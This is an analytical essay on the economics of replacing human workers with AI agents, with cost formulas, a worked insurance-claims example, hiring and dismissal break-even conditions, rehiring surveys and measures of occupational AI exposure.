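Some attempts fail, and somebody has to find out which ones. *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software written by agents, therefore adds two kinds of human time to the token bill: reviewing the output, and reworking the share that reviewers reject. Adding setup and missed errors gives a formula that works for most jobs:

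cost per acceptable output = S/N + a + v + (1 − p) × h + e × L

Here *S* is the setup cost and *N* is the number of outputs the firm spreads it over. One attempt costs *a* to run and *v* to check, and a share *p* of attempts pass the check. A person redoes the rest at a cost of *h* each. A share *e* of finished outputs contain an error that the checker missed, and each such error costs *L* on average.

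A firm could instead let the agent retry until it passes. At a pass rate of p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, and each one needs checking, so the expected cost per usable output changes from a + v + (1 − p) × h to (a + v)/p. At a 50 percent pass rate, the firm pays for two attempts and two checks on average.

Retrying a failed task helps only if each attempt has a fresh chance of success. Thompson (2026) explains in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, written with Damian Saccocio, that a two-thirds success rate can mean that the AI succeeds at any given task two times in three, or that it always succeeds at two-thirds of tasks and always fails at the rest. In the second case, retries waste money, and a person has to do the remaining third.

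Less checking also means more missed errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to put into checking, where more effort catches more errors. If the AI is less reliable than the worker, delegating without checking can lower the success rate. A firm can therefore make AI look cheap by cutting checking time (*v*), but the cost of missed errors (*e*) will rise later.

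### One claim at November 2026 prices

Suppose a handler spends an hour and a half on a typical claim. At $111,000 a year in pay and benefits, the handler costs about $53 an hour, or about $80 a claim.

OpenAI charges by the token, a piece of text averaging somewhat less than a word. Its GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. Suppose the agent takes 40 steps over a claim and writes 500 tokens at each. It starts with 20,000 tokens of policy and claim documents, and this grows to about 80,000 as it works. The model processes the whole file again at every step, for a total of about 2 million tokens of input. At full price, the claim costs $16.80. But OpenAI charges only $0.40 per million for input it has recently stored, and $10 per million to process new text and store it for half an hour. With storage, the claim costs about $2.40.

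A handler spends 20 minutes checking each result and accepts 70 percent of them. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly the same success rate for the best models of 2025 on text tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Setup costs $200,000, and the insurer has enough work for thirty handlers, or 41,600 claims a year. Finally, suppose that 2 percent of finished claims contain an error that a human handler would not have made, and that each of these errors costs $500 on average.

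| Part | Calculation | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | $200,000 ÷ 41,600 | $4.80 |
| Running | 40 steps with stored input | $2.40 |
| Checking | 20 minutes | $17.80 |
| Redoing rejected claims | 30% × $80 | $24.00 |
| Missed errors | 2% × $500 | $10.00 |
| Total in the first year | | $59.00 |

Tokens make up 4 percent of the total. A claim would still cost $56.60 if OpenAI gave them away, but almost $77 if checking took 40 minutes instead of 20. A cheaper model therefore saves little. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, a quarter of Astra's price and the same as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, but switching to Sol would save the insurer only $1.80 a claim. The insurer would lose money on the switch if the pass rate fell by even three percentage points.

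Careless engineering matters more. Without stored input, the total rises to about $73, erasing two-thirds of the saving over a human handler. The number of claims matters most. An insurer with only enough claims for one handler would pay $144 a claim for setup in the first year, and about $198 a claim in total.

### What firms pay

According to news reports in 2025, OpenAI planned to charge up to $20,000 a month for its most capable agents. At $240,000 a year, such an agent would cost more than twice as much as the median claims handler. The hourly price depends on how much work the firm can find for it. An agent that worked around the clock would cost about $27 an hour, and one that worked only office hours would cost about $115.

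Few firms could use an agent around the clock if people had to check everything it did. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) includes this limit in a simulation of programmers and agents working together. Most of the agents cost money only when they work, and any beyond the number the programmers can supervise sit idle at no cost. Agents in a few supporting roles cost a flat rate, so they keep adding to the bill after they stop improving the result.

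*Why AI Spending Is Soaring* (Daly, 2026) reports that usage-based pricing had replaced fixed licenses by late 2026 and that the bills surprised many customers. In April, Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that the cost of his team's computing was "far beyond the costs of the employees" (*AI can cost more than human workers now*, 2026). Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month (Fortune, 2026). *What Happens When AI Costs More Than Workers?* (Ashford, 2026) describes a startup, Swan AI, whose four-person team ran up a $113,000 bill in one month. At that rate, the bill would be $339,000 a year per person.

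These cases are weak evidence that AI costs more than people. Catanzaro's team works on deep learning, which needs a great deal of computing whether or not agents do anyone's job. Uber's overrun shows that it forecast badly, and its cap comes to $18,000 a year, about a sixth of what a median claims handler costs. Swan AI's chief executive boasted about the bill because the company meant to grow by buying AI instead of hiring, so its spending should be compared with the pay of the people it would otherwise have needed rather than the four it did hire.

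Some of the spending was also waste. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some tech workers treated high token use as a contest, with monthly bills above $150,000. Employers have since curbed this spending. *Tech Giants Ration Premium AI as Company Budgets Hold* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by November several large technology companies, most recently Apple, had set limits per employee, and companies were moving work to cheaper open models.

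Broader figures come mostly from consultants. MarketScale reports that 93 percent of organizations in a May 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey had exceeded their AI budgets. EY estimates that a customer-service interaction cost $0.04 in 2023, when a chatbot looked up an answer, and $1.20 in 2026, when an agent plans, uses tools and hands work to other agents. Neither figure measures what firms got for their money. A $1.20 interaction that solves the customer's problem is far cheaper than a $0.04 one that ends with a call to a person, once the cost of the call is counted.

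### Why the bill rises as tokens get cheaper

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, mainly because they have to reread the same material. In the claims example, the model processes 2 million input tokens for a file of 80,000, so it reads each part about 25 times. The consulting firm McKinsey lists rereading first among six reasons for rising bills, and estimates that an agent's task can use roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as solving a coding problem in a single answer. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) measured eight leading models on the same coding tasks and found a large gap too. It also tested whether the models could predict their own token use before starting.

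Agents also redo their own work. MarketScale cites McKinsey's estimate that 60 percent of spending on agents goes to rounds of checking, correcting and improving before the agent delivers anything. Any checking by staff costs extra. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites a finding that token use can differ by a factor of 30 between identical runs, though its own reruns varied by a factor of only 1.34. A claim that normally costs $2.40 would cost $72 at thirty times the tokens, so a firm that budgets from a single trial run could badly misjudge its costs.

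Falling prices for older models don't help a firm that always buys the newest. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 cost about $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $0.20 and $1.25 for an earlier lightweight model, according to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026). Four months later, GPT-6.2 Astra cost more than GPT-5.5. But its price per token is a poor guide to its price per claim. OpenAI says it trained its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries, which could make that model cheaper per task despite a higher list price.

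Finally, cheap tokens encourage people to use more of them. Fortune compares this to the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal. When usage grows for this reason, a bigger bill doesn't mean that substitution has become more expensive. For example, an insurer that spends ten times as much on tokens to handle twenty times as many claims has halved its running cost per claim.

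### When automation pays

Before AI agents existed in their current form, MIT FutureTech, a research group led by Neil Thompson, argued for counting the full cost of automation. Its 2024 study covered about 1,000 visual tasks across roughly 800 American occupations. Most earlier researchers had asked which tasks AI could do, but Thompson's group asked which ones a firm would choose to automate if it had to pay to build, install and maintain the system. At the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 percent of the wages paid for all the tasks studied.

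Thompson's explanation is fixed cost. A camera system that spots spoiled ingredients costs about as much to build for a corner bakery as for a factory that makes 70 million loaves a year, and only the factory saves enough labor to pay for it. The 23 percent figure comes from a study of the cost of building custom vision systems, while Catanzaro was describing a bill for computing. Fortune wrongly presented the two as supporting each other.

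A general-purpose model sold by the token is much cheaper to start using, so the group's 2026 research focused on the quality of the output. Mertens and colleagues took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET, ran examples of them through 41 models, and had workers with experience of the job rate the results from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant a manager could use the result without edits. Across all models, 60 percent of results reached that level, 50 percent matched an average worker's and 27 percent were better.

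AI's success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the time a person would need for the task. This favors giving AI longer tasks, since success on a task ten times as long saves ten times as much labor, provided that checking time doesn't grow as fast.

The best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60 percent in the spring of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues expect 88 to 97 percent by 2030, depending on the length of the task. They call this an upper bound because progress may slow. The newest models they tested are now more than a year old, so 70 percent is probably too low for late 2026. On the other hand, the study left out tasks where a language model seemed unlikely to cut the time needed by at least a tenth, and a short written example omits most of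 what a handler has to find in a real file.

At a 95 percent pass rate, the cost of redoing rejected claims in the example would fall from $24 to $4. Checking would still cost $17.80, because the handler would have to look at every claim to find the bad ones. If the insurer checked only a sample, about one in twenty of the unchecked claims would be bad.

### When one system serves many firms

A supplier can spread part of the setup cost over its customers. If a supplier spends D on a system that any insurer could use, each of *n* insurers bears D/n of that, plus the cost F of fitting it to its own records and rules:

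setup cost per firm = D/n + F

Suppose that $150,000 of the $200,000 goes on general claims software and $50,000 on one insurer's own systems. If 100 insurers split the cost of the general software, each pays $51,500 for setup. In the first year, an insurer with work for one handler would then pay about $37 a claim for setup instead of $144, and $91 a claim in total. That is still more than the $80 a handler costs, but if the setup lasts two years, the average falls to about $73. A supplier that sold one system to thousands of bakeries could lower the corner bakery's costs in the same way.

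These figures assume the supplier charges only what the system cost it. A supplier with no competitors could keep most of the saving. F also doesn't shrink as the supplier finds more customers, because it covers knowledge specific to this insurer. Small firms will therefore probably gain most in jobs that are much the same at every firm.

### Who checks the work

Checking costs the insurer over seven times as much as tokens. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect a similar imbalance to limit the whole economy. Their model gives every task two costs:

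cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

cost to verify = w × t / E

H is the complexity of the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is a firm's private knowledge. On the other side, *w* is the pay of the expert who checks the work, *t* is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, and E is the expert's experience.

Doubling the computing power halves the cost to automate but doesn't change the cost to verify. The time *t* before a mistake comes to light is days for a mistyped payment but much longer for a wrongly refused flood claim. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait, even if the review takes minutes, because the checker remains responsible until the outcome is known. More experienced people check faster but are paid more. If doubling an expert's experience tripled their pay, verification would cost 50 percent more.

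A firm can safely hand a task to AI if automating it costs less than the wage and checking the work costs less than the firm is willing to spend. Catalini and colleagues predict that when automation is cheap but checking is expensive, firms will often use AI without checking it, especially if others bear the harm. For example, an insurer loses money when it overpays a claim, but wrongly refusing one costs it nothing unless the customer challenges the decision. Catalini and colleagues also expect checking to become more expensive, because automating junior work removes the jobs in which future experts gain experience.

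The model is theoretical and uses no data, and some of its conclusion follows from its definitions. Once a machine can measure a check, such as a software test, the model counts it as ordinary work instead of verification, so the verification that remains is scarce by definition. MIT Sloan's press release *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time people need for checking as "fixed by biology". This goes further than the paper, in which better monitoring tools and better-trained experts both lower the cost of checking.

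AI can also check work, at a cost that falls with the price of computing, but Catalini and colleagues argue that the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. Suppose an agent gets 10 percent of claims wrong. A checker that catches 80 percent of errors, whatever their cause, would leave 2 percent of claims wrong. If half the errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, it would miss all of those, catch 80 percent of the rest, and leave 6 percent of claims wrong. A firm that assumed the checker was independent would expect only a third of the errors it actually got.

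Tests of AI checkers partly support the objection. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested agents that revised their work on computer tasks after AI critics reviewed it. Agents succeeded on 62.7 percent of tasks at $0.47 per attempt with one critic, and on 65.8 percent at $0.62 with four. A second round of review raised one model's score from 59.5 to 70.2 percent but lowered another's from 60.7 to 58.3.

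A gain of three percentage points is small but worth buying at these prices. If each failure cost $80 of a handler's time, the extra $0.15 would save about $2.50. Even with four critics, about a third of the attempts failed, and the insurer would still need someone to find the failures. The critics also worked on tasks with a known right answer, which an insurer doesn't have when it refuses a flood claim.

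## When AI beats a new hire and when it beats an employee

In the claims example, AI costs $59 a claim in its first year and a human handler costs $80. Those figures leave out the insurer's costs of hiring and dismissing a handler. Including them gives two break-even points, one for an empty post and a lower one for a filled post.

### Two conditions for the same job

Assume a person and an AI system would produce the same output. A new hire costs H to recruit and train, then w a month in pay, benefits and overhead for the T months the firm expects the person to stay. The total is H + w × T, or w + H/T a month.

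An AI system costs S to set up. It serves N jobs and lasts L months before the firm has to set it up again. Each job also costs a per month in running costs, including the staff time spent on checking. (N and L count jobs and months here, not claims and losses.) The firm saves money by leaving a vacancy to AI when

a + S/(N × L) < w + H/T

This is the *vacancy break-even*. Now take an employee who would otherwise stay another R months. Keeping them costs w × R. Replacing them costs D for the dismissal, which covers severance, pay during the notice period and legal advice, plus the monthly cost of AI for R months. Replacement saves money only when

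a + S/(N × L) + D/R < w

This is the *dismissal break-even*. H drops out because it is a sunk cost once the firm employs someone. It matters again only when that person leaves and the firm has a vacancy.

An AI system that meets the dismissal condition also meets the vacancy condition, but the reverse doesn't hold. Between the two break-even points, a firm that minimizes its costs keeps everyone it employs and hires nobody. As AI gets cheaper, hiring should therefore fall before layoffs rise.

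The median claims handler costs $9,250 a month. Hiring costs of $20,000, spread over a four-year stay, add $417 a month, so the vacancy break-even is $9,667. If dismissing a handler with four years left would cost $15,000, the dismissal break-even is about $8,940.

### The German figures

German firms spent about €11,100 to hire a skilled worker, according to the 2017/18 survey. The longer the worker stays, the less this adds to the average monthly cost of a job that pays €2,560 a month.

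| Expected stay | Hiring cost per month | Share of wage | Vacancy break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | €925 | 36% | €3,485 |
| 2 years | €463 | 18% | €3,023 |
| 5 years | €185 | 7% | €2,745 |
| 10 years | €93 | 4% | €2,653 |

In a stable job, counting hiring and training barely changes the threshold. The uncertainty about AI's cost is larger. In the claims example, ten more minutes of checking per claim would add about $1,000 a month to AI's cost, more than twice what hiring adds to the handler's. Half of German firms in the newest survey spent less than €5,700 per hire, or €95 a month over five years, so the effect of hiring costs is even smaller at a typical firm.

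Hiring costs can raise the break-even by 36 percent in jobs that skilled people leave after a year. The increase is probably smaller for most jobs that people leave that quickly, because jobs with high turnover tend to be cheap to fill. The average Californian workplace estimated that replacing a worker cost 9 percent of a year's pay, which adds 9 percent to the monthly cost of someone who stays a year.

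Dismissal costs also depend on length of service. Severance talks in Germany commonly start from half a month's pay for each year worked. For a worker who has served ten years and would stay another five, that is €12,800, or €213 a month over the remaining five years, so AI would have to cost less than €2,347 a month to be cheaper. For a worker who has served one year and would also stay another five, severance comes to only €21 a month, so AI could cost almost €2,540. Recent recruits are therefore the cheapest to replace, though German law makes employers consider age and length of service when choosing whom to lay off. Most American employers owe no severance by law, so layoffs there should follow a fall in hiring more closely.

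The faster AI gets cheaper, the shorter the period in which hiring falls but existing employees are not yet replaced. The handler's two break-even points are less than 8 percent apart. If the cost of AI fell by 5 percent a year, it would take about 18 months to get from one to the other. At 20 percent a year it would take four months, which is little warning. There is no warning if a system's cost is already far below both points when it arrives, as in the claims example, where the system costs about $6,800 a month.

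### When setup costs reverse the order

Because of setup costs, replacing all of a firm's workers with AI at once can become profitable before replacing only those who leave. Suppose that AI could take over whole jobs at an insurer with thirty handlers, about fifteen of whom will leave over the next two years. The system costs $200,000 to set up and lasts those two years. If the insurer uses AI only to fill vacancies, the system does an average of 7.5 jobs over that time, so setup costs $1,111 per job per month. If AI takes over all thirty jobs at once, setup costs $278 per job per month.

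If the insurer uses AI only to fill vacancies, it saves money once AI's running costs fall below $8,556 a month ($9,667 − $1,111). If it uses AI for all thirty jobs, it saves money once they fall below about $8,660, even after severance. As running costs fall, dismissing everyone would therefore become worthwhile slightly before using AI only for vacancies.

AI again beats a new hire before it beats an employee, as it usually does, when a supplier spreads the cost of general software over a hundred insurers and each pays $51,500 for setup. The break-even running cost is then about $9,380 for a vacancy and $8,870 for a dismissal. A fall in hiring is therefore a better early sign for AI that firms buy ready-made than for systems they build themselves.

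### When AI does only part of the job

The $6,800 a month in the claims example still includes work by handlers. A person spends 20 minutes checking each claim and an average of 27 minutes per claim redoing rejected ones, compared with the 90 minutes a claim once took. Almost $42 of the $59 is handlers' pay. The insurer could therefore go from thirty handlers to about sixteen. An insurer with one handler couldn't cut the post, and would gain only if the handler had other work to do in the time saved.

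Since seven or eight of the thirty handlers leave each year, the insurer could shed fourteen posts in just under two years without dismissing anyone. But introducing AI only as fast as people left would forgo about $1 million in savings, while dismissing fourteen people at $15,000 each would cost $210,000. When AI is this much cheaper, an insurer that cares only about cost will dismiss people rather than wait for them to leave.

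### Speed

The two conditions assume that a person and an AI system could start on the same day. German firms in 2022/23 waited about four months longer than they wanted for a skilled recruit. If a worker produces €3,200 a month and earns €2,560, leaving the job unfilled for four months costs the firm €2,560 in lost surplus. Spread over the worker's stay, this loss adds €43 a month to the cost of someone who stays five years and €213 a month to the cost of someone who stays one. The firm avoids the loss only if it already has a working AI system, because setting one up may take longer than recruiting.

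Speed and hiring costs favor AI most in temporary work. If an insurer needs extra handlers for three months after a flood, spending $20,000 per handler on hiring and training adds $6,667 a month and brings each handler's monthly cost to almost $16,000. The insurer could use an agency or hire people who already know the work, but AI could still be the cheaper choice even if it costs far more than a permanent employee.

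Expectations about AI can have a similar effect on permanent jobs. If a German firm thinks AI will take over a job in a year, it should spread the €11,100 over one year, even if the recruit would have stayed for five. Its vacancy break-even then rises from €2,745 to €3,485 before AI has improved. Firms can therefore cut hiring because of a forecast that may be wrong.

### The cost of rehiring when AI fails

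Some firms have replaced people with AI and then wanted them back. Reports of this from November 2026 rest largely on a survey by SHL, which sells assessments of job candidates and employees. Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, reports that 19 percent of SHL's American respondents said an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. Of the people asked back in the US and Britain, 51 percent wanted a substantial raise and 42 percent wanted written guarantees of job security.

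The 19 percent is a share of all the employed Americans in the sample, not of the workers whom AI replaced, as the headline on Hong's article says. Applied to the whole workforce, it would be some 30 million people. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 121,401 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first ten months of 2026, so 30 million is not credible, even if employers hide most such cuts. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) also notes that the reasons for the job losses were self-reported, and that an invitation to return is not a completed rehire. The survey is better evidence of what returning workers would ask for than of how many there are.

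Estimates of how often firms reverse job cuts vary widely. In a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32 percent of American hiring managers whose organizations had cut jobs because of AI later had to reinstate the same or similar roles. However, 39 percent of those managers gave higher demand as a reason, which is not a failure of AI. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, predicts that by 2029 firms will need to rehire 30 percent of the employees they replace with AI, often at a much higher cost. By contrast, Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that only about 5.3 percent of laid-off workers returned to their old employer, based on data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies. That figure covers layoffs of every kind and excludes roles refilled with somebody new, which Robert Half's survey includes.

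The only direct evidence on cost comes from a firm that sells career services for laid-off workers. Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) surveyed 600 human-resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year. Rehiring cost more than the layoffs had saved at 30.9 percent of organizations and canceled out the savings at 42.4 percent. The other 26.7 percent came out ahead. Careerminds summarizes this as 75 percent of organizations losing money, a figure that includes those that broke even. More than half of the respondents said the technology had needed more human oversight than they expected, so their firms had underestimated the running cost, a. Tilo (2026), in *AI rebounding will cost more*, quotes a Gartner analyst who blames employers for choosing how many people to dismiss before they know what the work requires.

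Both conditions can include the risk of failure. Let f be the chance that AI fails and the firm has to put a person back in the job. If the post was vacant, the firm then pays the hiring cost H after all, so its expected saving on hiring falls to (1 − f) × H. If the firm dismissed someone, it has already paid D, and it then also pays H and perhaps a higher wage.

If f is 30 percent, in line with Gartner's forecast, and the returning worker gets a 20 percent raise, or €512 a month, the vacancy break-even in the German example with a five-year stay falls slightly, from €2,745 to €2,690. For the worker with ten years' service, the expected cost of failure is 0.3 × (€185 + €512), or €209 a month, and the dismissal break-even falls from €2,347 to €2,138. The gap between the two break-evens widens from about €400 to about €550. The €209 may be too high, because a former employee needs less training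 than a stranger, but it leaves out the damage the AI did before the firm gave up on it.

If a worker returns with a raise after a failed attempt to replace them with AI, the raise also increases the price at which AI would be worth trying again. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports a management professor's advice that returning workers ask for a one-year renewable contract with a buyout clause, which would raise D. A worker who gets the raise without the clause is easier to replace the second time.

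### The human-AI substitution principle

In July 2026 a paper derived one threshold where the argument above has two. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model an organization that assigns each task to whichever person or AI agent costs less. Their cost for an AI agent doing frontline work is

AI cost = training cost ÷ number of deployments + running cost + capability cost + risk penalty

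The cost of a person is pay, which rises with skill, plus a penalty for risks such as errors, absence and turnover. The principle is that giving a task to AI lowers the organization's cost exactly when the total cost of AI is lower, which is close to a truism. The model also assumes throughout that extra capability adds no more to the cost of AI than extra skill adds to the cost of a person, and this assumption is the substantive part. Banerjee and colleagues present it as a premise that may fail in some organizations.

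Their first term works like S/(N × L), since both spread a fixed cost over many uses. The risk penalty covers unreliable output, legal exposure and damage to reputation, and an insurer that fears a lawsuit over a wrongly refused claim should add a similar penalty to *a*. But their cost functions have no separate terms for hiring, severance or length of stay. They count turnover as a risk of employing people, which raises the cost of filled and vacant posts alike. In their model, hiring and employment would therefore start to fall at the same AI cost.

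This difference affects another of the paper's results, that AI remains the best choice once it has become so, provided its cost never rises, the cost of people stays fixed and switching costs almost nothing. The reports of rehiring don't refute this, because the firms seem to have misjudged what AI would cost. In practice, though, switching is not free. A firm that has already paid for severance and setup keeps its AI until running costs rise above w + H/T, while a firm with staff keeps them until AI meets the dismissal condition. Two insurers with identical costs could therefore differ for years, one using AI and the other people, so the number of firms using AI would partly reflect their past choices.

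Banerjee and colleagues also find a skill level above which a worker costs more than a given AI agent. An agent that costs $6,000 a month, for example, is cheaper than any worker whose risk-adjusted cost is higher. The calculation holds the agent's capability fixed as the worker's skill rises, so it is informative only if the same agent can do the more skilled worker's job.

### When the wage moves

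Every comparison so far treats w as given. That is reasonable for one insurer, whose decision hardly affects what claims handlers earn. If most insurers filled their vacancies with AI, handlers would compete for fewer jobs, and their pay would probably fall.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models where this process ends, assuming that some finite amount of computing could do every kind of work and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Suppose that reproducing a handler's monthly work takes 1,000 units of computing, and that each unit would add $6 of output if used elsewhere in the economy. A handler who does the work frees up computing worth $6,000. At a monthly wage of $7,000, firms would use computers instead, and at $5,000 they would compete to hire handlers and push the wage up. The wage settles at $6,000, the value of the computing needed to reproduce the work.

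The result holds fully for work that machines also end up doing. Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or growing food, from *supplementary* work, such as crafts or hospitality. An economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows with it or becomes extremely valuable, so machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost.

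Wages don't fall to zero in this model, and Restrepo expects them to end up higher on average than before AGI. But they stop rising with output, which grows with the supply of computing, so labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. That end point may be far off. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would therefore have at least 8,000 times the capacity of all those computers, though AI may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job. The model assumes competitive markets and describes only the end point, not how fast wages would get there.

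Hiring and dismissal costs would affect whose pay falls first. If AI costs €2,560 a month, a firm will hire a person only when w + H/T is at most €2,560, so a recruit could earn at most €2,375 in a five-year job and €1,635 in a one-year job. A long-serving employee who would cost €213 a month to dismiss could earn up to €2,773. Starting pay should therefore fall before existing employees' pay, and most in jobs that combine high hiring costs with short stays. Where a minimum wage or a union agreement keeps pay from falling, vacancies would disappear instead.

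This is a problem for a definition of transformative AI based on current wages. In Restrepo's end state, AI costs the same as a person in every job that both do, so a definition that required AI to be cheaper than a worker would not be met even though AI had already transformed the economy. People would still be cheaper than AI in some supplementary jobs, so a definition that covered nearly all jobs might never be met. Wages may also rise sharply for a bottleneck job that machines can't yet do, and an AI system could then cross the threshold without having become any cheaper.

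The remedy is to use the wage from a date before AI affected it much and adjust it only for inflation, as Karnofsky fixed his list of tasks at 2016. The Future Fund's $25 an hour had this advantage, though it matched many jobs poorly. Compared with the handler's 2025 cost of $9,250 a month, AI at $6,800 would still count as cheaper after handlers' pay had fallen to match it.

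## What occupational task data can and cannot measure

A wage from a fixed date sets the price that AI has to match or beat. To claim that AI has crossed a threshold such as half of all paid work, one must also measure how much work AI can do at that price. Nearly all American attempts to measure this start from the same lists of tasks.

### From task lists to exposure scores

The O\*NET database lists tasks for around 800 occupations, including the claims handler's 29. Its surveys ask workers how important each task is and how often they do it, in bands from once a year or less to hourly or more, but not how many hours it takes. To estimate the share of work AI can do from these lists, researchers rate whether AI can do each task, average the ratings within each occupation, and then average across occupations.

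The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three coauthors. On their β scale, as Anthropic describes it, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if that would take extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of tasks for about 80 percent of American workers, and at least half for about 19 percent.

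These scores measure how much models speed up tasks, but people often read them as measuring whether models can replace workers. If every task in an occupation scored 1 and took half as long as before, the work would still need half the hours. Anthropic reports an average β of 94 percent for computer and mathematical occupations and 90 percent for office and administrative ones. Its chart labels this the share of tasks that models could theoretically perform, which overstates what β measures. For some tasks, though, the ratings are probably too low by now, since they reflect the models of early 2023.

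Scores of this kind also have a poor record as forecasts. Anthropic mentions a prominent measure of how easily jobs could move abroad, which put about a quarter of American jobs at risk, but most of those jobs still had healthy growth a decade later. Anthropic also found no correlation between β and the government's projections of each occupation's growth from 2024 to 2034.

### What people already hand to AI

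In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a second measure, *observed exposure*, based on records of how people use its Claude models. A task counts only if a model could theoretically speed it up and it appears often enough in work-related use. Tasks that people hand over entirely get full weight, and tasks they do with Claude get half. Each task also counts in proportion to the time it takes.

Suppose claims handlers spend 50 percent of their week reading files, 30 percent writing letters and 20 percent interviewing customers. They hand the reading over to Claude entirely, draft the letters with Claude, and interview customers without it. Their observed exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 65 percent.

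For computer and mathematical occupations, the figure was 33 percent, about a third of what β suggests. Programmers had the highest score of any occupation, at 75 percent, while 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero. Laws, missing software and the need for human checks explain some of the gap between the measures. For example, Eloundou and colleagues gave the top score to authorizing drug refills, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it.

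The Anthropic Economic Index is Anthropic's series of reports on Claude usage. For the latest edition, published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also asked users what share of their work tasks AI could do on its own, and linked about 9,700 replies to records of the respondents' Claude use. The users' estimates were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than β. Anthropic says one reason is that not everyone does every task listed for their occupation. A claims handler who never attends mediations, for example, could reasonably give AI a larger share than the list implies. People with at least 15 years' experience put AI's share about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did.

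The index is a poor guide to the whole labor market. Computer and mathematical workers made up about 30 percent of respondents but only 4 percent of American employment. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for 4 percent of sessions, so most managers were probably using Claude for other tasks. The records also exclude use of other companies' models.

A task's share of sessions can also differ from its share of working time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7 percent of researchers' Claude sessions in a November 2026 study but an estimated 27.6 percent of their working time.

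### How a job survives when AI does 80 percent of it

Suppose a claims handler has ten tasks that each take four hours a week, and AI takes over eight of them. Every claim still needs the other two, interviewing the customer and negotiating the settlement. If claims are plentiful, the handler can spend all forty hours on these two tasks instead of eight, and close five times as many claims. Even if the AI did its eight tasks instantly and for free, the handler could not close more than that, because there would be no hours left for more interviews.

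Checking lowers the limit. If the handler needs a quarter of the old time to check the AI's work, a week's worth of claims takes eight hours of interviews and negotiation and eight hours of checking. The handler then closes 2.5 times as many claims. In general,

output multiple = 1 / (1 − s + s × c)

where *s* is the share of working time that AI takes over and *c* is the time needed for checking, as a fraction of what those tasks used to take. Here s is 0.8 and c is 0.25.

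If the number of claims stays the same, an insurer with thirty handlers now needs twelve. If cheaper claims handling brings in 2.5 times as many claims, the insurer still needs all thirty, and if it brings in more than that, the insurer has to hire. The same 80 percent is therefore consistent with a 60 percent cut in jobs, no change, or growth.

Economists call a job an O-ring job when one weak part can spoil the whole product. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Anthropic cites work by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb suggesting that employment in such a job may not respond until AI has reached every task in it.

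In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August employees' interactive agents were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. Reading everything the agents produced would have taken even nontechnical employees half their working week, so employees built tools to monitor the agents. Code per person and sales per representative both rose, so the limit on how much employees could read did not stop output from growing. Few employers will have faced this limit as severely, because Anthropic makes the agents and uses them more than almost any other firm.

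The same logic applies to timing. *Brief #1* from the Windfall Trust, which follows research on AI and the economy, summarizes a theory by Philip Trammell in which automation matters little until it covers most of a sequence of linked tasks. Its effects would then arrive later and faster than a task-by-task estimate suggests. This is compatible with Mertens and colleagues' finding that AI's abilities rise gradually across a broad range of tasks. Success rates could rise slowly for years while few jobs disappear, until AI can do the last tasks that kept people in them.

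### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Exposure ratings are judgments about work, made without having AI try it. Two benchmarks from 2025 instead have AI do the work and compare the result with a professional's.

OpenAI built the first, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), by picking high-earning knowledge occupations from the sectors that contribute most to American GDP. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, these were the five highest-earning, mainly digital occupations in each of nine sectors. The dataset covers 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year, and has 1,320 tasks that end in a document, spreadsheet, presentation or similar product. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. Another expert in the field then ranks the AI's version and the human's without knowing which is which.

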